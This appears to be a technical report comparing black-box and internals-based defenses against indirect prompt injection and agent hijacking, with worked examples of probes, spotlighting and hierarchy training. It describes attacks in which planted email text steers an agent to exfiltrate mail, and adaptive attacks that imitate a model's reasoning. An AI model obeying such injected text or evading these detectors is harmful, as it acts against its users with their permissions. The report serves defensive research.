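# Black-box and internals-based defenses against agent hijacking: what the evidence shows

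## Agent hijacking and how defenses are scored

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act for its user, such as by reading a mailbox, opening web pages, editing files or making payments. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker places in such text for an agent to encounter while doing its user's task. *Agent hijacking* happens when the injection works and the agent carries out the attacker's task with the user's permissions.

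Many writers use "prompt injection" and "agent hijacking" interchangeably, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, does in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The distinction matters because agents often ignore the injections they read, and a defense that detects injections well may still be poor at preventing hijacks.

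### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, and the model responds with a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the *tool output* (an email, a web page, a file) to everything the model has processed so far. The software then runs the model again, and the model produces either another tool call or a reply to the user. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, identifies adding tool output to the model's input as the weakness, because anyone who can alter a document that the agent will fetch can write into that input.

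Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The model calls the mail tool, which returns six emails, five of them ordinary. The sixth is from a stranger and contains hidden text directing the assistant to send recent internal correspondence to an outside address, much like the example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. If the model next writes a summary, the attack has failed. If it calls the send tool with the stranger's address, the software will run that call like any other, because the user gave the assistant permission to send mail, so the attacker doesn't need a password. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists commercial products on which such attacks have worked, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

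The model can act on the sixth email because the request and the email reach it as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by keeping the query separate from the form's contents, so that the database engine never executes the contents. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. He concludes that developers may never fully stop prompt injection and should design systems to limit the damage.

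Developers use role tags to mark each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train the model to give tool outputs no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work. They trained a classifier to recognize, from a model's internal activity, which tag enclosed a text. They used the same web text under every tag, so the classifier could learn only from the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where changing the tags made almost no difference to how it classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. It gave these passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags attributed everything to the user.

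That result comes from one conversation on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found similar results on other models. The confusion also matters in real attacks, where a model can treat a command as the user's because it sounds like the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

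### Where a defense can act, and what it reads

A defense can act at several points as the email assistant runs. Before the model reads the sixth email, an *input filter* (a separate classifier or model) can screen the text and block it, or *spotlighting* can mark or transform the text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. While the model processes the email, its training may lead it to disregard the command, and a detector may find signs of the injection in its internal activity. Before the software runs the send call, another check can compare the call with the user's request. In some products, Anthropic uses detectors on incoming tool outputs and a classifier on outgoing tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

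A defense can stop the attack and still leave the user without the summary. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, which identifies contaminated text and blocks the response, from prevention, which aims for the model to finish the original task despite the injection.

This report mainly compares black-box defenses with internals-based ones. A *black-box defense* uses only a model's inputs, outputs or training and never reads its activations at run time. An *internals-based defense* reads the model's hidden states or attention while the model processes text. A *hidden state* is the vector of numbers the model holds for one token at a given layer. The simplest internals-based detector, a *linear probe*, takes a weighted sum of those numbers and outputs a score. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu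 and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states just before the agent began its reply, after it had received the tool output but before it had taken any action.

The *instruction hierarchy* ranks who may instruct the model, with tool outputs at the bottom. Developers teach it through further training, which changes the model's weights and therefore its hidden states. It still counts as a black-box defense because nobody reads those hidden states while the agent is running. A filter or a probe gives a score for every email, but a model with hierarchy training raises no separate alarm, so researchers can only count how often attacks against it succeed.

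"Black-box" and "white-box" also describe attackers. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge but may be able to send queries, and a "gray-box" attacker is somewhere in between. The attacker's access is independent of the defender's. In Dong and colleagues' set-up, the defender reads hidden states, while the basic attacker can only plant text and knows which fields the agent will read. A stronger version of the attacker also knows the user's identity and the tools' specifications. Conversely, a filter that judges text alone is a black-box defense, but if its developer publishes the weights, an attacker can download them and mount a white-box attack on the filter.

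### Counting successful attacks

*Attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and these fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

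The success rate per attempt does not determine how many scenarios are broken after repeated attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken a given scenario with probability 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, about 67%, and roughly 27 of the 40 scenarios would have been broken. Only 13 were, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post first published in January 2025, reports a similarly uneven effect of repetition in tests of five attacker tasks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries. If every try had carried the same independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the tasks must have often failed even when repeated.

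The attempt-level rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who sends one email to each of ten thousand strangers. If the attacker has a single target and can keep writing, the scenario-level rate and the number of attempts behind it matter instead. Neither rate measures how much damage a successful attack does. The five tasks in CAISI's average ranged from sending an innocuous email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

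### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each tool output a score, and the operator sets a *threshold* above which the score raises an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. At 1%, the detector flags 10 of every 1,000 harmless emails. Instead of blocking the output, an alarm may send the case to a *second check*, a slower and more expensive review, for instance by another language model that reads the whole conversation.

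*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a score that needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Take three attacks with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and four harmless emails with scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10. Of the 12 possible pairs, the attack scores higher in 11, all except 0.70 against 0.80. The AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. What the operator gets from this detector depends on the threshold:

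| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 0.92 in every row.

The same thing happens with real detectors. Kale and Vishwanath trained linear probes on six open models in the standard way and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probes also flagged a median 80% of *clean twins* (the same moments of the same tasks without the injected text) in applications they had seen in training. A badly placed threshold explains only part of this, because the median AUROC also fell to 0.87 when clean twins were the only harmless cases.

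A summary score also includes performance at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares two text classifiers that score 0.9985 and 0.9979 on a related overall measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. When the comparison covers only false-alarm rates below 10%, the classifier with the lower overall score leads by 0.937 to 0.850. Detectors have to work at these low rates because harmless text far outnumbers attacks in real traffic. On harmless inputs chosen to be difficult, no threshold brought the false-alarm rate of the classifier with the higher overall score down to 5% while still catching at least half of the attacks.

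A more useful figure is the share of attacks caught at a fixed low false-alarm rate, often 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC, but sets the threshold on the same harmless cases used in the test. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Performance can also drop sharply on new data. The developers of PromptGuard, a lightweight text filter, reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the *PromptShield* (2025) tests, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold.

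A high catch rate may overstate how much a defense protects if the agent would have ignored most of the caught attacks anyway. Dong and colleagues label a case positive whenever the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. Kale and Vishwanath use the same kind of label for training but also measure the share of *successful* attacks that a probe flags, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

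### AgentDojo

Many of the studies use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated agents in four environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. Pairing every user task with every attacker task in the same environment gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs. The injections appear where an outsider could plausibly have written, such as in an email body or a file.

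When a run ends, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Besides attack success, they measure how many user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, and how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects. A defense that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would lower both of these measures.

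The benchmark is now dated, so a low success rate for its attacks on a new model is weak evidence of security. In the original tests, agents solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the ready-made attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Anthropic now says its models have saturated most public prompt-injection benchmarks.

### A ladder of attackers

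The weakest attacker uses a fixed set of injections written without regard to the defense. A test against this attacker is called a *static test*. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on static tests because it is easy to build a defense that stops a given attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

One step up the ladder, the attacker can try an injection, see only whether it worked, and revise it. This is already an *adaptive attack*, and either a person or a program can carry it out. CAISI measured how much this step helps attackers. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing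 attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

An attacker who also receives the system's scores or probabilities can tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate level of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. At their highest level, the attacker holds the weights, observes the hidden states and computes gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change any internal or output value. More access does not necessarily lead to a better attack. Text comes in discrete tokens that cannot change by small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable enough that they generally recommend searching over wordings directly.

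Researchers disagree about how strong an attack a defense should have to withstand. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive toward the attacker, who practices on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually does not know the target set-up and risks detection with every failure. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster offers no real security. Anthropic's point has some force for products whose weights are secret, but secrecy protects them less than it seems to. NIST notes that some attack strings computed on open-weight models transfer to closed ones, so an attacker with no inside access to a product can do the computing on an open-weight model.

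## How filters, spotlighting and instruction hierarchies work

Developers first tested most input filters, spotlighting techniques and instruction hierarchies on fixed sets of attacks, often with models that are now years old. The success rates from those tests are mainly of historical interest, because attackers who later adapted to the defenses succeeded much more often.

### Input filters

The simplest filter is a small classifier that learns from examples to label texts as clean or contaminated by an injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) built one in *DataSentinel* to compare with their own method. They took 500 clean news texts and made 500 contaminated ones by adding an injection to each. A ready-made encoder turned every text into a vector, and a small neural network learned to tell the two groups apart.

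Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are classifiers for use in real applications. Developers can download Prompt Guard 2 and run it themselves. With Prompt Shields, they send the user's prompt and any documents the model will read to a cloud service, which reports whether it detected an attack. Despite its name, *PromptShield* is a separate academic project. Its developers trained their detector on both chatbot conversations and the more structured inputs that applications send to models, and aimed for few false alarms. The mix matters because people often give chatbots commands, and a filter that flagged every command would be useless.

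A classifier of this kind works if new attacks resemble the ones in its training data and can be recognized from the text alone. The text is often not enough. For example, an email that asks for last month's sales figures may come from a colleague or a thief, and a filter that receives only the email has no information about what the user wanted.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, following written instructions instead of learning from training examples. In the simplest version, the judge reads the untrusted text and answers whether it contains an injection. Liu and colleagues used this version as another comparison. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge the rules on whose instructions take priority, the entire conversation and the latest response from the model being judged. The judge scored its confidence that the response followed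 the rules from 1 to 5. A judge that sees the user's request has the information to recognize that forwarding the inbox has nothing to do with summarizing it. But it also has to read the attacker's text, so it protects the agent only if that text doesn't hijack the judge too.

*Known-answer detection* uses this weakness as a test. The detector gives a separate language model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret key while ignoring the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel uses a random seven-character string as the key and flags an email exactly when the model's output does not contain the key.

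An ordinary model isn't very good at this. It may resist an injection and repeat the key, so that the detector misses the attack, or lose track of the key while reading a harmless text. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to fall for injections *more* easily. Their training alternates between two steps:

1. A simulated attacker searches for text that leaves the detection model still repeating the key but makes the agent's model carry out the attacker's task.
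2. Training adjusts the detection model so that it drops the key when it reads such text and repeats it when it reads clean text.

L is the detection model's loss on the key, which is low when the model repeats the key. The second step minimizes −L(contaminated text) + β·L(clean text), where β sets the weight given to clean texts.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 contaminated texts from nine existing attacks. It missed at most 7% of the texts from any one attack and flagged almost no clean texts. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of computer-optimized attacks and flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks. The tests covered tasks such as spam detection and summarization, but no agents using tools. DataSentinel also relies on the injection pulling the detection model away from its own task. It was less effective when the attacker wanted the same task done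 with a different result, such as a different verdict from a spam checker.

### Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed a defense that needs no detector. Software first transforms the untrusted text. The *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, then explains the transformation and tells the model never to obey anything in the transformed text. They described three transformations, shown here on a harmless sentence that an overeager agent might still take as a command:

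| Transformation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `Please reply by noon.` |
| Delimiting | `<<Please reply by noon.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Please^reply^by^noon.` |
| Encoding | `UGxlYXNlIHJlcGx5IGJ5IG5vb24u` |

Delimiting marks only where the untrusted text starts and ends. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the marking runs throughout. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard way of representing data with 64 ordinary characters, and the model has to decode it before doing its task.

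Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker each time the software runs the model. A marker of five symbols from a set of 30 has 24.3 million (30⁵) possible values, so a leaked old marker is of little use to an attacker. For encoding, they prefer base64 to simple letter-substitution ciphers, whose output an attacker can control more easily.

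Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection telling the model to reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, about half of the attacks succeeded without spotlighting, 3.1% with datamarking and none with encoding. When it answered questions about them, 8.0% succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4. The tests used 2023 models without tools, so they did not measure whether spotlighting prevents harmful actions such as emailing out someone's correspondence.

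Hines and colleagues also cut the attack success rate to below 5% by putting a few example attacks and correct responses in the system prompt. They didn't trust this result much, because it is hard to write examples that don't resemble the attacks in the test.

It isn't clear why spotlighting helps. Hines and colleagues suggest that the transformation may move untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but they say they don't clearly understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation. Google's version inserts a special token every eight characters, which would split the sample sentence into "Please r", "eply by " and "noon." When Google's researchers varied the parts of the defense, they found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger injections. If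 that is right, showing the model where the text came from helps much less than garbling familiar attack phrases. The finding comes from a summarization task with Google's variant, so it may not apply to the other transformations.

Under either explanation, the software has to identify which text is untrusted. This is usually easy for an email, since the software fetched it. The model also has to follow the rule about marked text, and nothing outside the model enforces that rule.

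*Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the email example, the software would add "Summarize this morning's messages" again after the six emails, so that the user's request is the last instruction the model reads. This relies on the model following the repeated request over any instructions in the emails. It probably helps most against injections meant to replace the user's task. An injection that adds a second task doesn't conflict with the repeated request, so the model could do both.

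Guo and colleagues tested sandwiching and several other additions on two models. Sandwiching made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. In a version of GPT-5-Mini with more hierarchy training, the additions brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and some reduced both.

### Instruction hierarchies

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compare language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They propose training the model to rank its instructions by source. System messages from the developer come first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and tool outputs. OpenAI has since separated its own system messages from those of outside developers, which now rank between system messages and user messages.

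The training has to teach the model to follow lower-level instructions that are compatible with higher-level ones and ignore those that aren't, because a model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless. For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues start with a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They split it across levels, for example by putting the request for a poem in the system message and the request for Spanish in the user message. They then train the model to give the response it would have given to the whole request.

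When instructions conflict, the model is trained to give the response it would have given if it had never received the lower-ranked one. To make training examples with tool outputs, Wallace and colleagues took existing records of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the first, added these injections to the search results, and kept the original answer as the training target. In the email example, the model would be trained to write the same summary whether or not the sixth email contains a command. The training treats every instruction in a web page or other tool output as conflicting, even a harmless one.

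This blanket rule matters because a ranking alone would not stop many hijacks. Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a process of elimination that starts with all possible responses and applies each level's instructions in turn, from the system level down. At each level, responses that don't comply with that level's instructions are removed. If that would leave no responses, the level's instructions are ignored.

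Suppose the user wants a summary in English and an email contains an instruction to reply only in French. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the email. But if the email instead contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model can both write the summary and forward the inbox, and under a literal reading of the definition it should. To prevent this, the model needs a further rule that tool outputs have no authority of their own. An early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, had such a rule. As quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it required models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information by default.

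Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and reported improvements of up to 63% in robustness to system message extraction, which is a different problem from agent hijacking. Robustness also improved by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of training, including injections through tools other than a browser. Those tools were new to the model, but the injections came from the same attack-writing model as the training attacks. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

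Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. OpenAI used the hierarchy in a product, GPT-4o mini. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found it did little against common injections.

An instruction hierarchy depends on every piece of text having the correct tag. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to follow a hierarchy gives more influence to anything inside a privileged tag. If the software mistakenly puts an attacker's text under the user's tag, the training gives that text more influence. Even correct tags may not be enough, since the tags had little effect in Ye and colleagues' tests.

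### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), from UC Berkeley, had already proposed a simpler, two-level scheme. The programmer supplies, as separate inputs, a *prompt*, which the model should follow, and *data*, whose instructions it should never follow. This separation imitates the fix for SQL injection.

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of text, so StruQ's software joins the prompt and the data with special separator tokens and removes anything in the data that could imitate them. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. In both kinds of example, the correct response follows only the prompt.

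The software can stop attackers from forging separators, but only training makes the model treat them as boundaries. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on the Llama and Mistral models. On Llama, the success rate of attacks that another language model wrote and refined fell from 97% to 9%. Attacks that used the model's gradients to search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

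*SecAlign* (2024) introduced preference training, which shows the model a response to avoid as well as one to imitate. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives a version of the recipe intended for agents:

1. Take a task from a standard training set, such as summarizing an article.
2. Take another task, such as translating a sentence, and insert it at a random position in the article, using one of several attack styles.
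3. Have the original model do each task separately. The summary becomes the preferred response and the translation the rejected one.
4. Train the model on the contaminated article with *direct preference optimization*. Compared with a frozen copy of the original model, this makes the summary more likely relative to the translation.

Placing the injection at a random position and using the model's own responses both limit the side effects of the training. If every injection came at the end, the model might simply learn to ignore the end of a document. If a person had written the preferred summaries, the model might also learn that person's style.

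Both methods rely on the application to separate trusted text from untrusted text. They also need training on short, single tasks to generalize to attacks with other wording and, in an agent, to long sequences of tool calls. Wallace and colleagues object that StruQ trains a model to ignore all instructions in the data, while a hierarchy lets it follow compatible ones. But their own training also teaches the model to ignore all instructions in tool outputs. An agent trained either way could struggle when a user asks it to carry out the steps in a colleague's email.

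Preference training can also teach a hierarchy with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level scheme that takes into account how serious each violation is.

### OpenAI's newer hierarchy training

OpenAI's newer training pits the model against an attacker that adapts to its current weaknesses. Each task in Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge has a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message and a short program that checks the response. For example, the system message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and the program would search the response for it. During training, an attacker model writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model and uses the result to revise it. The model being trained then responds to the final message and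 earns a reward if its response passes the check.

The tasks are kept easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so that a failure comes from mishandling the hierarchy rather than from the task's difficulty. A program checks the answers because the trained model could learn to fool a judge model. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the average score on tests for excessive refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

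The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Most of these benchmarks test conflicts between a user's instructions and those of the system or developer. The evidence is mixed for injections in tool outputs. The model's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of agent attacks, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

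The attacker in IH-Challenge could revise its messages but never learned from one task to the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained the attacker as well, and replaced PIN puzzles with realistic agent tasks such as reading email, browsing and writing code. In each round, the attacker may change one tool output or a few unprivileged files. It tests drafts on the defending model before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the injection achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task. The attacker trains against many different defenders because, in early experiments with only one, it tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

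OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), an early version of the attacker discovered injections that imitate the model's own reasoning. These exploit the kind of confusion Ye and colleagues measured. They succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models.

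The announcement also gives a 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for direct injections, where the user is the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt for indirect injections, the kind that hijack agents. On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

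This training should help against strangers' attacks to the extent that they resemble attacks GPT-Red has found. GPT-Red's developers acknowledge that people may come up with scenarios or whole classes of attack that it has not found.

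## How detectors that read a model's internals work

Internals-based detectors differ mainly in which internal numbers they read and in what their developers trained them to predict.

### Hidden states and linear probes

When a model reads an email, it turns each token into a vector of numbers and updates that vector in a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models Dong and colleagues tested, has 36 layers. In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, a further calculation transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to the vector it received. The hidden state at layer 20 is the vector after 20 of these updates. It usually contains thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

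Most of these detectors read the last token's hidden state, for two reasons. It is the only hidden state that can reflect the whole input, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model also uses it to predict the next token.

A linear probe turns a hidden state *h* into a score in two steps:

z = w·h + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps *z* to a value *p* between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimate of the probability of an injection. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe raises an alarm whenever *z* is above zero.

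Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and the probe had weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −0.6. For an email with an injection and a harmless one, it might give:

| Email | h | z | p | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With injection | (2, −1, 0.5) | 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Harmless | (0.5, 1, 1.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 | 0.31 | No |

Training finds the weights. Each example has a label *y*, which is 1 if there is an injection and 0 if there isn't, and training minimizes the average loss over N examples:

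L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss on the injected email is −log 0.73, or 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the email had been harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. To reduce the loss, a training step moves *w* by a multiple of (y − p)h. One step of size 0.5 on the injected email would raise its *p* from 0.73 to 0.86.

Training a probe doesn't change the language model. Dong and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer, and the best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. An operator would therefore have to choose a layer for each model, using labeled examples that aren't part of the final test. Small neural networks did worse than the linear probe in their comparison.

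### What a probe on an agent learns to predict

An agent's input grows with every tool call, so a probe can produce a new score each time the agent is about to act. Dong and colleagues read the model's internals at the start of its turn, where the signal was strongest. For Qwen3-8B, the best layer's AUROC on unfamiliar settings was 0.98 at the start of the turn and 0.79 after the model had written its tool call. Reading at the start also leaves time to stop the action.

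The label depends only on the latest tool output, so it can change during a run. In the email example, the label is 0 when the assistant has read only the user's request, and 1 when it has just received the six emails. If the assistant then opens the user's calendar and finds nothing suspicious, the label returns to 0, even though the malicious email is still in its input.

The examples came from AgentDojo, where an injection appears only if the agent opens the item that contains it. Dong and colleagues planned 61,608 runs for each of seven models and a smaller set for Kimi-K3. For Qwen3-8B, about 15% of the moments were labeled 1. The rest included moments before and after the injection arrived, and moments from runs in which the agent never opened the poisoned item. Kale and Vishwanath warn that a probe learns whatever separates such examples, which may include where injections usually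 appear in a conversation.

### Comparing the model before and after it reads

A hidden state also reflects the user's request, which can vary endlessly. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, tried to remove this variation by comparing each state with an earlier one. Their detector, TaskTracker, takes one reading after the model has processed the request alone and another after it has processed the request with the external text. The difference is the *activation delta*:

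Δ = h(request + external text) − h(request)

For the email assistant, the baseline is the model's state after it reads "Summarize this morning's messages." Reading six ordinary emails also produces a nonzero delta from that baseline, so the detector has to learn how the delta differs when one of the emails adds a task.

Abdelnabi and colleagues wrapped both inputs in a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. They read the last token's state without having the model answer. When they asked for written answers, the models often gave generic ones or named tasks nobody had set.

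The simpler version of TaskTracker is a linear probe on the delta. The other version uses *metric learning*, which trains a small network to place similar things close together. The network takes in states from several layers and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each training example combines a request, the same request with clean text, and a request with text containing an injected task. The loss is

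max(0, d(request, clean) − d(request, injected) + 0.3)

where *d* is the squared distance between two of the network's output vectors. If the clean case is at distance 0.2 and the injected case at 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes them further apart. The loss reaches zero once the injected case is at least 0.3 further from the request than the clean one. In tests on Llama-3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean text and 1.30 for text with an injected task and a sentence urging the model to follow it.

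TaskTracker can train without examples of attacks because its developers define an injection by where an instruction comes from, whether or not it is harmful. They inserted trivia questions, translation tasks and everyday instructions into half of the encyclopedia passages used for training. The method still needs labels showing which passages contain an inserted task. The full training set had over 800,000 examples, but a linear probe did about as well with 40,000.

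Like the blanket rule in hierarchy training, this definition has the drawback of covering instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. TaskTracker also assumes that the external text comes after a request, so a developer would have to divide an agent's long run into pairs of request and external text.

The distance can help locate an injection within a text as well as detect it. When Abdelnabi and colleagues fed a passage to Mixtral 8x7B word by word, the distance started to grow at the injected task and kept growing as the model processed more of it.

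### Tracking attention to the user's request

Attention gives a more direct view of which text a model is using. Each layer has several *attention heads*. For each token, every head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. These weights add up to 1, and a higher weight lets a token contribute more. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined the weights for the last token of the input. Certain heads put much of their weight on the original instruction when the data was clean, but that weight moved to the attacker's instruction when the data contained an injection. The attacks that succeeded most often caused the largest shifts.

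Only some heads behave this way. To find them, Hung and colleagues used a trivial instruction with 30 generated sentences, then added a simple injection to each sentence. For each head, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of the total weight on the instruction, with and without the injection. They kept the heads for which

(μ_clean − 4s_clean) − (μ_attack + 4s_attack) > 0

Suppose a head puts an average weight of 0.60 on the instruction in clean cases, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Four standard deviations below the clean average is 0.48, and four above the attack average is 0.36. The difference is 0.12, so the head qualifies. The requirement is strict, since a head would fail it if its weights in clean and attacked cases overlapped much.

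At run time, the detector averages the weight these heads put on the user's request and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free. It needs no trained classifier, but an operator still has to pick the heads and the threshold. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the method in agents and replaces the threshold with a trained classifier.

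Attention to the request can fall even when there is no injection. The attention weights add up to 1, so a long document could draw weight away from the request. This may be why Attention Tracker flagged almost every clean document on two long-text benchmarks when *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it.

### Reading the external text on its own

Zou and colleagues' own detector, PIShield, gives a language model the external text without the user's request. It then applies a linear probe to the last token's hidden state at one layer of the model, which is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default. They trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, setting aside a fifth of the examples to choose the layer.

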